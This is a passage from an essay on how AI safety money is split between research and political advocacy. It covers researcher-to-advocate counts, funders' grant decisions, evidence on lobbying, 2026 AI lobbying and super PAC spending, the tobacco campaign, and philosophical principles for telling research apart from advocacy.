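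His best evidence comes from his own meetings. In December 2024, people in at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a representative's district office asked him for something that would explain what a data centre is. Someone had to talk to these people, but doing so required no new research.

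### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn and sorted people by job title, counting "fellow" and "policy analyst" as research and "government relations associate" and "communications director" as advocacy. He divided managers and support staff according to what their colleagues did. He left out technical researchers, government employees, most professors and anyone who opposed regulating AI.

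Two of his exclusions affect the ratio. He left out the ten people at his own centre, because they were about to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, and counting them as researchers would raise it to 4.0. He has not published the list of names, because some of the organisations prefer to keep a low profile, but he offered to show it to people with questions.

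Job titles are a rough guide to what people do, since many researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe allowed for this by supposing that 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professional advocates. That would add the equivalent of ten advocates, and researchers would still outnumber advocates by almost three to one.

The count doesn't show what the ratio should be. For that he relies on an analogy with building houses, in which a crew of 1,000 carpenters should include a surveyor but a crew of two should not, because the surveyor's work is useful only to the extent that carpenters build on it. The analogy works if research reaches governments only through advocates. But officials can also act on research themselves. RAND's researchers gave their ideas directly to the White House, and AI safety institutes have adopted tests without a campaign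 for them.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, repeats the 3.6 figure but applies it to "US AI safety" as a whole. The ratio for the whole field would be higher, because Green-Lowe left out the technical researchers. The essay adds that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentions "takeover", and concludes that the field has not put its case to enough people. That is probably part of the explanation, though some of the organisations that made submissions may have heard the case and disagreed with it.

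### Policies without a sponsor

Green-Lowe also listed eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out in enough detail to adopt. In 2020, for example, the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested that companies promise to share most of any enormous profits from AI with the rest of humanity. Its paper included possible profit brackets, but nobody had written the clause that a company would add to its charter. In 2021 another group suggested that the government promise not to prosecute AI companies under antitrust law for agreeing on safety standards, but nobody had drafted the letter for an official to sign.

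He invited corrections and didn't consider every idea neglected. When a reader asked about transparency rules, he named three bills in Congress that already dealt with them.

A proposal can go unused because it has no advocate, but also because it is unpopular, impractical or premature. An advocate could, with effort, make a proposal more popular, but could do little to fix a bad idea. Kingdon's policy windows can also take years to open, so a proposal that nobody is promoting in 2025 isn't necessarily wasted. Green-Lowe's list is better evidence that drafting is neglected. Writing a sample clause takes little work compared with the research behind it, and it would make the proposal ready to use if a window opened.

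### Why the funders said no

Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the question, which he disclosed. His centre needed money, and if funders undervalued advocacy in general, their refusal to fund it was weaker evidence against the centre itself. By his account, it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, with at most ten full-time staff. Three offices had accepted its edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed.

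Open Philanthropy wrote to him that the centre's likely impact did not clear its "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) organisations, whose less favourable tax treatment makes donations scarce. It praised the centre's thinking on policy but had doubts about its "political aptitudes" and its record as a lobbyist. Longview told him it had more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. Neither funder gave him a score or named a target he had missed.

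Green-Lowe suspected bias among AI safety funders. He looked up the staff who assess grants at five of them and counted the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with political experience. He concluded that the staff were funding the kind of work they knew. He may be right, but their backgrounds don't show why they rejected an application, and some of the funders also consulted outside political specialists.

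One commenter on his appeal for money warned that when every major funder has passed on an organisation, they may know something unflattering that they won't publish, so an outsider who steps in is likely to be making a mistake. A former employee of the centre later wrote that it had hired too quickly and lacked technical expertise, and that nobody really knew what impact it had had. The former employee still thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high, and estimated that advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding.

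Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, writing separately as lukeprog, saw the same main obstacle as Green-Lowe, which Muehlhauser called "the lack of political will". He doubted that public argument could do much about it while the evidence of danger was so unclear. In his personal view, most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. His examples included export controls on chips, the EU's code of practice and companies' safety policies. Many of those people were lobbying officials in the everyday sense, so his view supports quiet advocacy as well as research. He also said there was a shortage of promising right-of-centre AI policy groups, not of money to fund them.

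Another commenter brought up *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop, which Vice President Vance had read. The commenter said that research had taken up most of the effort and was instrumental to the forecast's success. Green-Lowe replied that the main text was an advocacy document, a dramatic story with a good ending and a bad one, and that the research was on supporting pages for readers who wanted it. Both descriptions seem fair.

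### What money buys in Washington

Advocacy's record in Congress is weaker than Green-Lowe's argument might suggest. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues that lobbyists worked on in Washington between 1999 and 2002. They interviewed people on each side, measured each side's resources, and checked what had happened to policy four years later.

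On about 60% of the issues, nothing had changed. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, as did the side that gave more in campaign contributions. But the side with more high-level government officials working for its position won 78% of the time.

This does not show that lobbying has no effect. Rich and poor groups often ended up on the same side, which made the two sides' resources more equal. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying, so a wealthy industry that spends heavily to keep a favourable law may only be protecting what it has already won. Equal efforts can also cancel out. Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of passing, its supporters' campaign would raise that to 60%, and its opponents' campaign brings it back to 50%. An observer would see no effect, but if either side had not campaigned, the chance would have moved by ten percentage points.

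Joshua Kalla and David Broockman avoided this problem with an experiment published in 2016. A liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district and had donated to political campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that the visitors were constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff took part in 12.5% of cases when the office knew about the donations, compared with 2.4% when it did not.

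The experiment shows that donors can meet powerful people more easily, but it doesn't show that they change votes, and it tested only one group making one request. Access still matters to anyone who wants policymakers to hear their findings. If two evaluators have tested the same model and one arrives with a group of donors, a senator is more likely to hear that evaluator's results in person. The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings suggest that a small group can reach congressional staff without buying access, though most of those staff were probably fairly junior.

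### Lobbyists as extra staff

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) proposes an explanation for why allies would matter so much more than money. In their theory, lobbyists mostly give information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already agree with them, rather than buying votes or changing minds.

The theory assumes that a senator cares about more issues than her staff have time to work on. For example, her staff might have 100 hours to divide between a farm bill that needs 70 and a bill on AI testing that needs 60. She can't do both, so she chooses the farm bill. A lobbyist then offers to do 30 hours of work on the AI bill by summarising the evidence, suggesting wording and finding out which colleagues might support it. The AI bill now needs only 30 hours of her staff's time, so she can work on both bills without having changed her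 opinion of either.

This theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if their job were to persuade. A legislator who opposes AI testing wouldn't use a lobbyist's 30 hours of work on it, even for free. The theory also fits ALEC's success with busy state legislators and Karnofsky's impression of lobbyists.

If Hall and Deardorff are right, much lobbying is a way of delivering research. A lobbyist can summarize the evidence faster if a foundation has already paid for the studies. But some of what she supplies is not research in any ordinary sense, such as a list of undecided senators and an idea of what each of them wants in return.

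Their theory models how legislators spend their time. It doesn't measure how many laws lobbyists have changed, and it doesn't cover everything that advocates do. A lobbyist can help members of Congress who already agree with her, but if none do, someone has to persuade legislators or help elect different ones.

### AI lobbying in 2026

AI companies have been spending more on lobbyists. These figures cover only the federal government:

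| Period in 2026 | Who | Spending on lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Eleven technology, social media and AI companies, with their trade associations | $20 million |
| January to June | Google | About $6.5 million |
| January to June | Microsoft | About $5 million |
| January to June | Anthropic | $3.53 million |
| January to June | OpenAI | $2.22 million |
| July to September | Meta | $5.9 million |

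The first-quarter total comes from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). The Financial Times first reported the half-year figures, which appear in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta's figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, but OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own. By the second quarter, Anthropic was spending more than the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes a further spike in the third quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties.

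These sums are small next to research budgets. Coefficient Giving's commitments in August 2026 alone were about 60 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in half a year. But this comparison understates spending on political influence, because disclosed lobbying leaves out advertising, think tanks and work in the states. Green-Lowe has guessed that the true cost of influencing Congress is at least three to ten times the disclosed figure. The two companies also disagree about regulation, so some of their lobbying probably works in opposite directions.

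### The 2026 elections

Much more of the new money went into elections, through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant support from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a related non-profit,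 on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. Public First's spending is hard to class as philanthropy because the rules it supports would apply to one of its main backers.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, though Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Public First's spending was more than seven times the roughly $2 million that Green-Lowe says donors had given the Center for AI Policy. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks may have affected who won the seat, but they probably had much less effect on how its holder will vote on AI.

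Leading the Future may also have wanted to deter other legislators from sponsoring AI bills. If Bores's experience did deter them, the $8.1 million could still have been well spent, but nobody has shown that it did. Later events suggest that the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge, while most of the primary money had gone to competitive races. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

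The November results gave little evidence against his view. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, the most they spent on any competitive general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million.

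Super PACs can inflate their success rates by backing candidates who would win anyway. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network claimed a success rate of about 92%, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In an earlier count, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Crypto groups accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million the two industries spent, so these results are better evidence about crypto's spending than about AI's.

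A candidate who lost after a super PAC spent millions supporting her might have lost by more without the money. Democrats also won control of Congress, so Republican candidates would have been at a disadvantage whoever paid for their advertisements. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped to shape several important races, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Their opponents have been organising and protesting, which is also advocacy. The year's results are therefore stronger evidence against expensive election advertising than against advocacy in general.

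### The tobacco campaign

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, spent about $700 million on reducing tobacco use over nearly two decades from 1991. It is much harder to tell which part of that money worked than to evaluate spending on an election, which at least has a winner and a date.

The foundation paid for research on which policies reduce smoking, trained people to help smokers quit and to run campaigns, and supported coalitions pressing for higher taxes and smoke-free laws. It helped start the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, now one of the best-known anti-smoking groups. As a private foundation, it would have been taxed on lobbying, so the state coalitions had to find lobbying money elsewhere. Between 1991 and 2009, the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 26% to about 21%.

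Campaigns for higher cigarette taxes combined research with advocacy. Economists, some funded by the foundation, estimated that a 10% increase in price reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%. Campaigners took such estimates to state legislators and could tell them roughly how many teenagers a tax would deter and how much revenue it would raise. Many states then increased their taxes.

Suppose a state needed both the economists' estimate and the campaign to pass its tax. The economists and the campaigners could each claim all the credit, since the tax would have failed without either group, and their claims would add up to 200%. An evaluator could split the credit equally, but only as a convention. She could learn more by comparing states that had only the research with states that also had a campaign. However, published research was available in every state, so the comparison couldn't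 show what a campaign achieves without it, and the states with strong campaigns probably differed in other ways.

Smoking was also falling for other reasons. It had been declining since the 1960s. Leaked company documents damaged the industry's reputation in the 1990s, and in 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion, then raised their prices to cover it. The foundation can't take credit for the whole fall of five percentage points, and neither its researchers nor its campaigners can be sure how much they contributed.

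### A worked comparison

A donor still has to choose between the two, and a simple formula at least shows what the choice depends on:

expected consequence = added chance of changing each decision × size of the change × number of decisions × years it lasts

The figures below are invented. The campaign is for a single state law. The research produces a safety test that 30 governments and agencies might adopt. Size is scored from 0 to 10.

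| | $1 million campaign | $1 million research grant |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance for each decision | 5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Size of the change | 8 | 2 |
| Number of decisions | 1 | 30 |
| Years it lasts | 5 | 10 |
| Expected consequence | 2 | 3 |

The campaign scores 0.05 × 8 × 1 × 5 = 2, and the research scores 0.005 × 2 × 30 × 10 = 3. Research wins, but it doesn't take much to reverse the ranking:

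| If one assumption changes | Campaign | Research |
|---|---|---|
| The research adds 0.3 points to each decision, not 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| It reaches 15 decisions, not 30 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Its effects last 5 years, not 10 | 2 | 1.5 |
| The campaign adds 10 points, not 5 | 4 | 3 |

The added chance is the hardest of these assumptions to estimate. A donor can count the governments that are considering AI rules and look up how long similar rules have lasted. But changing the added chance by a fifth of a percentage point reverses the ranking in the first row, and the experiment with Brazilian mayors had a standard error of 5.3 points. Opponents make the campaign's figure just as uncertain. If a rival network's spending cut the campaign's added chance from 5 points to 2, the campaign's score would fall to 0.8.

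The formula leaves out speed, which would favour the campaign if the most important decisions about AI are only a year or two away. It also treats the two grants as independent, which the tobacco case suggests is wrong. Suppose the research adds 0.5 points to each decision if advocates promote it, and 0.1 points otherwise. Without advocates, the research is worth 0.6 points in total. A campaign that also promoted the test would then be worth 4.4 points: 2 for its own law and 2.4 for the extra use of the research. Green-Lowe described a similar situation in 2025, with a stock of finished research and too few people to promote it. But where advocates are already working and have no good test to promote, the same research grant is worth 3 points, and a second campaign for the same law might add very little.

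## Can any principle separate the two kinds of funding?

A research grant and a campaign might differ in kind even if their effects are similar in size, as a gift differs from a theft of the same amount. The difference might depend on the funder's intention, whether the work recommends a policy, who receives it, whether it persuades by reasons or by pressure, whether the funder controls the conclusions, or whether other people can check and rebut it.

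A good principle should classify the obvious cases as most people would, and it should be based on a difference that matters. A rule that every grant under $100,000 is research would be easy to apply, but nobody would have a reason to care about that distinction.

### The funder's intention

A grant seems political if the funder makes it to change what governments decide. That explains why Open Philanthropy's grant to RAND, which was meant to produce information for policymakers, looks more political than a grant to a mathematician who studies how AI models work internally, although both pay for research.

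Effects often don't match intentions, though. The companies that funded Henry Manne's economics course for judges had heard a pitch about antitrust, but the judges who attended seem to have sent more defendants to prison. Intentions are also mixed and hard to observe. Three trustees may approve a grant for three different reasons, and the foundation will probably publish the most respectable one.

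It is easier to find out what a funder would count as failure. If a sound study was never used by any government, a foundation that would still be satisfied with it was paying for research, and one whose staff would call it a waste of money was paying at least partly for political change. Outsiders can apply this standard by reading grant agreements and the funder's own reviews of past grants. It would class much AI safety research as political, since Coefficient Giving itself points out that national institutes have adopted tests it funded.

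### Recommending a policy

Many researchers would separate research from advocacy by the word "should". On this view, an evaluator who reports that a model helps amateurs attack a water plant is doing research, and she becomes an advocate when she adds that Congress should require tests.

The political scientist Roger Pielke offers a finer division. *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, the opening chapter of his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, begins with a visitor who wants somewhere to eat and a local who could help. The local can play four roles:

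- A pure scientist takes no part in the decision. She might publish research on nutrition and leave the visitor to find it.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as which restaurants are open.
- An issue advocate tries to narrow the visitor's choice, often to a single restaurant.
- An honest broker sets out the options, or adds some that the visitor hadn't thought of.

The roles distinguish quite well between a brief that lists three options and a draft bill. They do not discredit advocacy, which Pielke calls "fundamental to a healthy democracy" in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. He mainly objects to a fifth type, the "stealth issue advocate", who hides advocacy behind a façade of science.

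Suppose the evaluator tries 400 prompts, publishes the 12 that produced dangerous answers, and says she takes no position on legislation. Almost all readers would still come away from her report wanting a new rule. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Pielke thinks the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also became a stealth advocate, by slipping assumptions into its analysis.

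A reader could catch such cases by ignoring the word "should" and looking at which options the report leaves open. That is hard for one person to judge, because everyone has biases and few people know all the options. Pielke therefore thinks committees make better honest brokers than individuals. A committee on AI whose members all had the same funder would lose much of this advantage.

Some scientists want a stricter separation. Ulf Büntgen, a geographer at Cambridge, argued in 2024 that scholars should have no vested interest in the results of their studies, as Varsity reported. In reply, van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe (2024), in *Challenging the neutrality myth in climate science and activism*, called value-free science unattainable and undesirable, and denied that activism necessarily biases research. They have a point, because a researcher who wants AI regulation can still run a fair test,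 and peer reviewers can look for mistakes regardless of her views. For *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) interviewed 47 climate specialists in Britain and the United States about the dispute. Opponents of advocacy feared biased science and the abuse of scientists' authority, while supporters spoke of defending science and of a duty to warn people.

Stating a view openly may harm a researcher's credibility less than she fears. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. Some read a neutral version, while others read one in which the scientist urged everyone to remove their tiles. Readers found the advocate more credible overall than the neutral scientist, especially in his care for society, though they were no more likely to feel called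 to action.

The advocate's version was also longer, admitted uncertainty and mentioned that he had removed his own tiles, so his advocacy may not explain the whole difference. Few people have strong feelings about paving, but a survey experiment with 1,235 Americans, described in The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*, also found that most kinds of policy advocacy did not make a fictitious climate scientist less credible. Neither experiment tested legislators, who may be more suspicious. If the results apply to AI, researchers have less reason to hide their views, and stealth advocacy is harder to excuse.

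### Who receives the work

One possible principle is to separate research from advocacy by its intended audience. Researchers write for anyone who wants to know, while advocates write for people who can give them what they want. The same report can therefore look like research when published in a journal and like advocacy when sent to a senator. An interpretability paper can succeed if only other engineers read it, but a lobbying contract achieves nothing if the lobbyist never reaches an official.

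The experts who advised Governor Newsom addressed their report to someone who was about to make decisions about AI, but he had asked for it, so they weren't lobbying him. Conversely, a think tank can post a paper online for anyone to read when its staff only care about reaching one person who works for a Senate committee.

A better test is whether the author gives both sides the same material at the same time. If the evaluator sends her findings to a bill's sponsor and its main opponent, either can use them, but if she withholds them from the opponent until after the vote, she is behaving like a campaigner. The test works for documents but not for fellowships, because a fellow can't advise two rival senators at once.

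### Reasons and pressure

The most promising principle is whether the money influences officials by giving them reasons or by putting pressure on them. A reason bears on whether a policy is good, whereas pressure changes what will happen to an official who opposes it. For example, a test showing that a model can help attack a water plant gives a senator a reason to support an AI bill. A super PAC that threatens to spend $8 million against her unless she supports the bill puts pressure on her without telling her anything about AI.

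The distinction matters because an official can reject a reason that turns out to be bad, but she can't remove a threat by finding a mistake in it. A government that responds mainly to good reasons should also make fewer mistakes.

In a simple model, a senator adds how good she thinks a bill is to what a yes vote would do for her career, and votes yes if the total is above zero. The numbers are invented:

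| Situation | Merit of the bill, in her view | Effect of a yes vote on her career | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| After a convincing study | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| After a super PAC's threat | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| After a weaker study that makes headlines | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

The convincing study and the threat both win her vote, but only the study changes her mind about the bill. The last row is difficult because the weaker study is honest research but works mainly as pressure. It moves her opinion a little, but she still thinks the bill is bad. She votes for it because, after the headlines, people would blame her if an attack happened.

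Advocacy can also work by giving reasons. Much lobbying consists of expert help for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, and an election advertisement can tell voters a true and relevant fact about a candidate. Even a thousand letters from constituents may give officials a reason. If a council is choosing between a baseball stadium and an ice rink, the number of people who want each one bears directly on which to build, though a count of opinions has no bearing on whether an AI model can help someone attack a water plant.

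And some spending is neither, such as paying a fellow's salary or drafting a clause for a senator who already wants the bill.

The principle therefore works better for individual effects than for whole grants. One test is whether the official would have made the same choice if she had known who was paying and had nothing to gain or lose. An evaluation would usually pass this test, and an attack advertisement would usually fail it. A lobbying contract might have some effects that pass and others that fail.

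### Influence and impact

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between political "impact" and "influence" helps to show what reasons and pressure have in common. His *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* defines a person's impact as the difference she can make on her own, by voting for or choosing one decision over another. Her influence also includes the difference she makes by leading or inducing others to believe, vote or choose as she does.

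Dustin Moskovitz has enormous influence on AI policy, but he has only one vote in an election, so his impact there is no greater than his neighbour's. A senator has more impact than either of them when an AI bill comes to a vote. Research grants and lobbying contracts don't give donors a vote in the Senate, so both can buy only influence.

Dworkin did not think unequal influence was wrong in itself. He described two objections to a Rockefeller's political influence. One is that nobody should have so much more influence than other citizens, wherever it comes from. The other is that this influence comes from an unjust share of wealth and helps the rich keep and multiply their advantages. Dworkin thought the second objection was enough. If a society had shared its wealth fairly, he saw no defect in some people having more influence because they had spent more on study and training and others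 wanted their advice.

This seems to favour research over lobbying, because senators may consult an evaluator who has spent ten years learning how AI models work. But the donor only paid for that learning, so one can think that the evaluator has earned her influence and her funder has not. If a donor's fortune is unjustly large, Dworkin's objection to its source applies whether the money pays an evaluator or a lobbyist.

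### Experts and citizens

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano) puts equal political power at the centre of democracy, so the influence of experts is a problem for his view. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose a society's aims, including the trade-offs between them, and experts and politicians work out how to achieve those aims. He gives citizens this choice because people disagree deeply about values and there is no publicly accepted way to identify moral experts.

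In AI policy, an evaluator could estimate the chance that a model causes a disaster, while citizens decide how much delay they would accept to avoid one. On this view, a donor who pays for the estimate helps citizens get what they want, but a donor who pays to change how much risk they accept competes with other citizens over the aims of policy, with far more money than most of them have.

The two jobs are hard to keep apart. Miščević (2020), in *The Limits of Expertism*, doubts that citizens can easily agree on goals and argues that experts and laypeople should deliberate about them together. Few people could say whether they want AI systems to do most human work until someone explains what that would be like, and the explanation would probably affect their answer.

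Citizens also need some assurance that the experts are serving their aims. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, describes four mechanisms that Christiano relies on:

- Solidarity: citizens can trust experts who share their aims and background.
- Overlapping understanding: people who share part of an expert's knowledge can follow some of her reasoning and notice when it goes wrong.
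- Competition: experts with different political views look for evidence that their rivals have ignored.
- Sanctions: experts who are careless or dishonest lose trust and positions.

Prijić-Samaržija objected that these might produce good decisions but still leave citizens trusting blindly. Christiano accepted this and now thinks citizens need reasonable confidence that the system is working. For that, they should be able to tell when specialists think a party's science is seriously deficient, though they don't have to understand the science themselves.

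A single dominant funder could weaken competition, because the people best able to criticise an AI evaluation may hope for a grant from the foundation that paid for it. Arata Kochi made a similar complaint about malaria research. Funding researchers who disagree with one another would help, and so would a second large funder with different opinions.

### When money chooses the reasons

Even if officials responded only to reasons, someone would have to fund the work that produces most of those reasons. Christiano's *Money in Politics* (2012) lists four ways in which money affects a political system: it can buy votes on laws, act as a gatekeeper that helps set the agenda, shape the opinions of legislators and the public, and give its owners independent power to limit which policies succeed. Research funding doesn't buy votes, but it can easily act as a gatekeeper and shape opinion.

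Suppose half of all honest studies of AI testing are favourable, as are half of all honest studies of making developers liable for harm. Donors fund 20 studies of testing and two of liability, and advocates pass only the favourable ones to a senator. On average, she receives ten studies supporting testing and one supporting liability. Testing looks ten times better supported to her, even though nobody has lied to her or threatened her.

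If she knew how many studies the donors had paid for, she would see that the policies had the same success rate. A public register of funded studies, including unpublished ones, would therefore correct part of the error. But it would not provide the 18 missing studies of liability, so she would still have more reason to be confident about testing than about liability.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, argues that Congress has in effect outsourced policy analysis to privately funded institutions. Politicians also don't give all arguments equal attention. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, describes the economist Anthony Downs's argument that politicians pay more attention to affluent people's views because they know that affluent people are watching them.

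This objection weakens the inference that a donor who pays only for reasons has little power. Such a donor could decide which arguments most officials hear without threatening anyone. But reasons still differ from pressure, because the senator can ask for a study of liability, and a critic with no grant can point out that one is missing.

### Control over the conclusions

Perhaps research funders pay to find an answer, while advocacy funders pay people to promote an answer the funders have already chosen. An evaluator can usually report that a model is safe and keep her grant, but a lobbyist who decides halfway through a contract that the client's bill is a bad one has to keep quiet or resign. The Gates Foundation's evaluation of its teaching programme fits this distinction well, since the foundation paid for a report that found the programme had largely failed.

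Jaan Tallinn's two 2025 grants are harder to separate this way. He gave general support to both METR and Encode, so on paper he has no more control over which bills Encode supports than over what METR measures. A funder can also get the answer it wants by choosing researchers who already believe it, without controlling their work.

Predictability may separate the two kinds of funding better than control does. Before a study begins, the funder could ask several outsiders what it will conclude. If they think a yes and a no are equally likely, the result will carry one bit of information. If they are 95% sure of a yes, it will carry only about 0.29 bits on average. Some predictable studies are still worth doing, as when engineers test bridges they expect to hold. But a donor who pays for 20 studies whose conclusions everyone can guess is probably buying support more than knowledge.

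### Checking and rebutting

Researchers normally publish their methods, so a rival can repeat the work and find any mistakes. But when a lobbyist talks to a senator in private, opponents can't rebut what the lobbyist said because they don't know what it was.

The evidence behind some AI evaluations is almost as private. For example, much of the evidence behind METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic was private. An evaluator who discovers how to attack a water plant has good reason to withhold the details. An election advertisement, by contrast, is public, so the other side can reply the same day, though the same voters may not see the reply.

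Anyone can dispute a published conclusion, but checking the evidence for it takes access and expertise. When an evaluator can't publish her evidence, she could show it to a specialist who isn't paid by the developer or by her own funder. Readers would still have to trust somebody, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's word.

### Seven kinds of spending

The table applies all six principles to typical examples. "Yes" means that the item resembles advocacy in that respect.

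| What the donor pays for | Meant to change policy? | Recommends a policy? | Aimed at officials or voters? | Works by pressure? | Funder controls the conclusion? | Hard to check or rebut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability grant | Seldom | No | No | No | No | No |
| Evaluation | Often | Seldom | Partly | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Policy brief | Yes | Usually | Yes | Seldom | Sometimes | No |
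| Draft bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Government fellowship | Often | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lobbying contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Usually |
| Election advertisement | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The interpretability grant and the lobbying contract differ in almost every column, which is probably why the distinction seems obvious to people who have examples like these in mind. The items between them combine features of both. A draft bill is an open attempt to direct legislators, but anyone can read it and object to a clause. A fellow has no script and threatens nobody, but gives advice in private meetings that outsiders can't check.

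### Does quiet influence deserve more scrutiny?

A critic could argue, against the usual intuition, that research needs closer scrutiny than lobbying. When a lobbyist asks for a change to a bill, an opponent will often pay for a reply. The influence of research is harder to trace, and it may shape what a committee debates long before the committee meets, as the work on compute thresholds may have done. Reopening a question that research has settled is harder than amending a clause, so the best time to object is when someone funds the research.

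But funders can't rely on research to help their side as they can rely on a lobbyist, who would soon lose the client for giving opponents their best argument. A study can find nothing, surprise the people who paid for it or help their opponents. Epoch AI's work, for example, helped both the supporters and the critics of compute thresholds.

This reply is better as a defence of single studies than of a funder's whole portfolio. Any one study of testing might surprise its funder, but a funder that pays for 200 studies of testing and none of liability will never get a surprising result about liability. Critics would therefore learn more from a funder's full list of grants than from searching each paper for bias.

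### The symmetry test

People are likely to judge a principle partly by whom it favours. One safeguard is to change the funder's name and keep everything else the same. Suppose Coefficient Giving pays a university $500,000 to study whether licences for AI developers would reduce accidents. The researchers choose their methods and may publish whatever they find. Now suppose OpenAI makes the same grant on the same terms. Anyone who says Coefficient's grant is not political because it pays researchers to produce reasons has to say the same about OpenAI's.

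The grants may come with different terms. OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange requires researchers to submit their publications for review, and a critic can fairly object to that if they would also object to a foundation doing it. The funders' interests also differ. A licensing law could cost OpenAI money, so readers have some reason to trust its study less, as they do with a drug company's trial. But this is a reason to doubt the evidence, and it doesn't justify classifying the company's grant as advocacy and the foundation's as research.

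Philanthropists can have financial stakes too, as Moskovitz did in Anthropic. But a donor with no profit motive, such as a retired engineer who owns no shares in any AI company, might give $10 million for research into whether fears about AI are exaggerated. A supporter of AI safety who calls this gift propaganda, but describes an equally independent grant for research on AI's dangers as science, is objecting to the answer the research is expected to reach.

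RealClimate (2024), a blog written by climate scientists, argues that people who disagree with a scientist's advocacy often object to the act of advocating, which saves them from defending their own values. The same argument applies equally to critics who object to AI safety donors funding think tanks but not to technology companies doing the same.

### One line, one scale or several differences

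A sharp line between research and advocacy would require a feature that all research has and all advocacy lacks. American tax law comes close to drawing one for certain documents, since a single sentence telling readers to write to their senators can turn an exempt study into lobbying. None of the six principles draws a line that is as clear and also matches what people mean by research and advocacy.

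The difference is also hard to treat as one of degree, because the principles don't put grants in roughly the same order on a scale from pure research to pure advocacy. An election advertisement is much further from research than a fellowship is when judged by pressure, but closer when judged by how easily outsiders can check and answer it. Someone could weight each principle and add up the scores, but the ranking would then depend on the weights.

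The table better fits a third description, in which the two kinds of funding differ in several ways that need not occur together. "Research" and "advocacy" are still useful words for cases like the interpretability grant and the lobbying contract, where nearly all the differences do occur together. For the cases in between, it is more useful to ask about the particular difference that matters. An official who receives a think tank's brief on AI testing needs to know who paid for it, what it leaves out, and whether anyone the funder doesn't pay has checked it, but she doesn't have to decide whether it is research.
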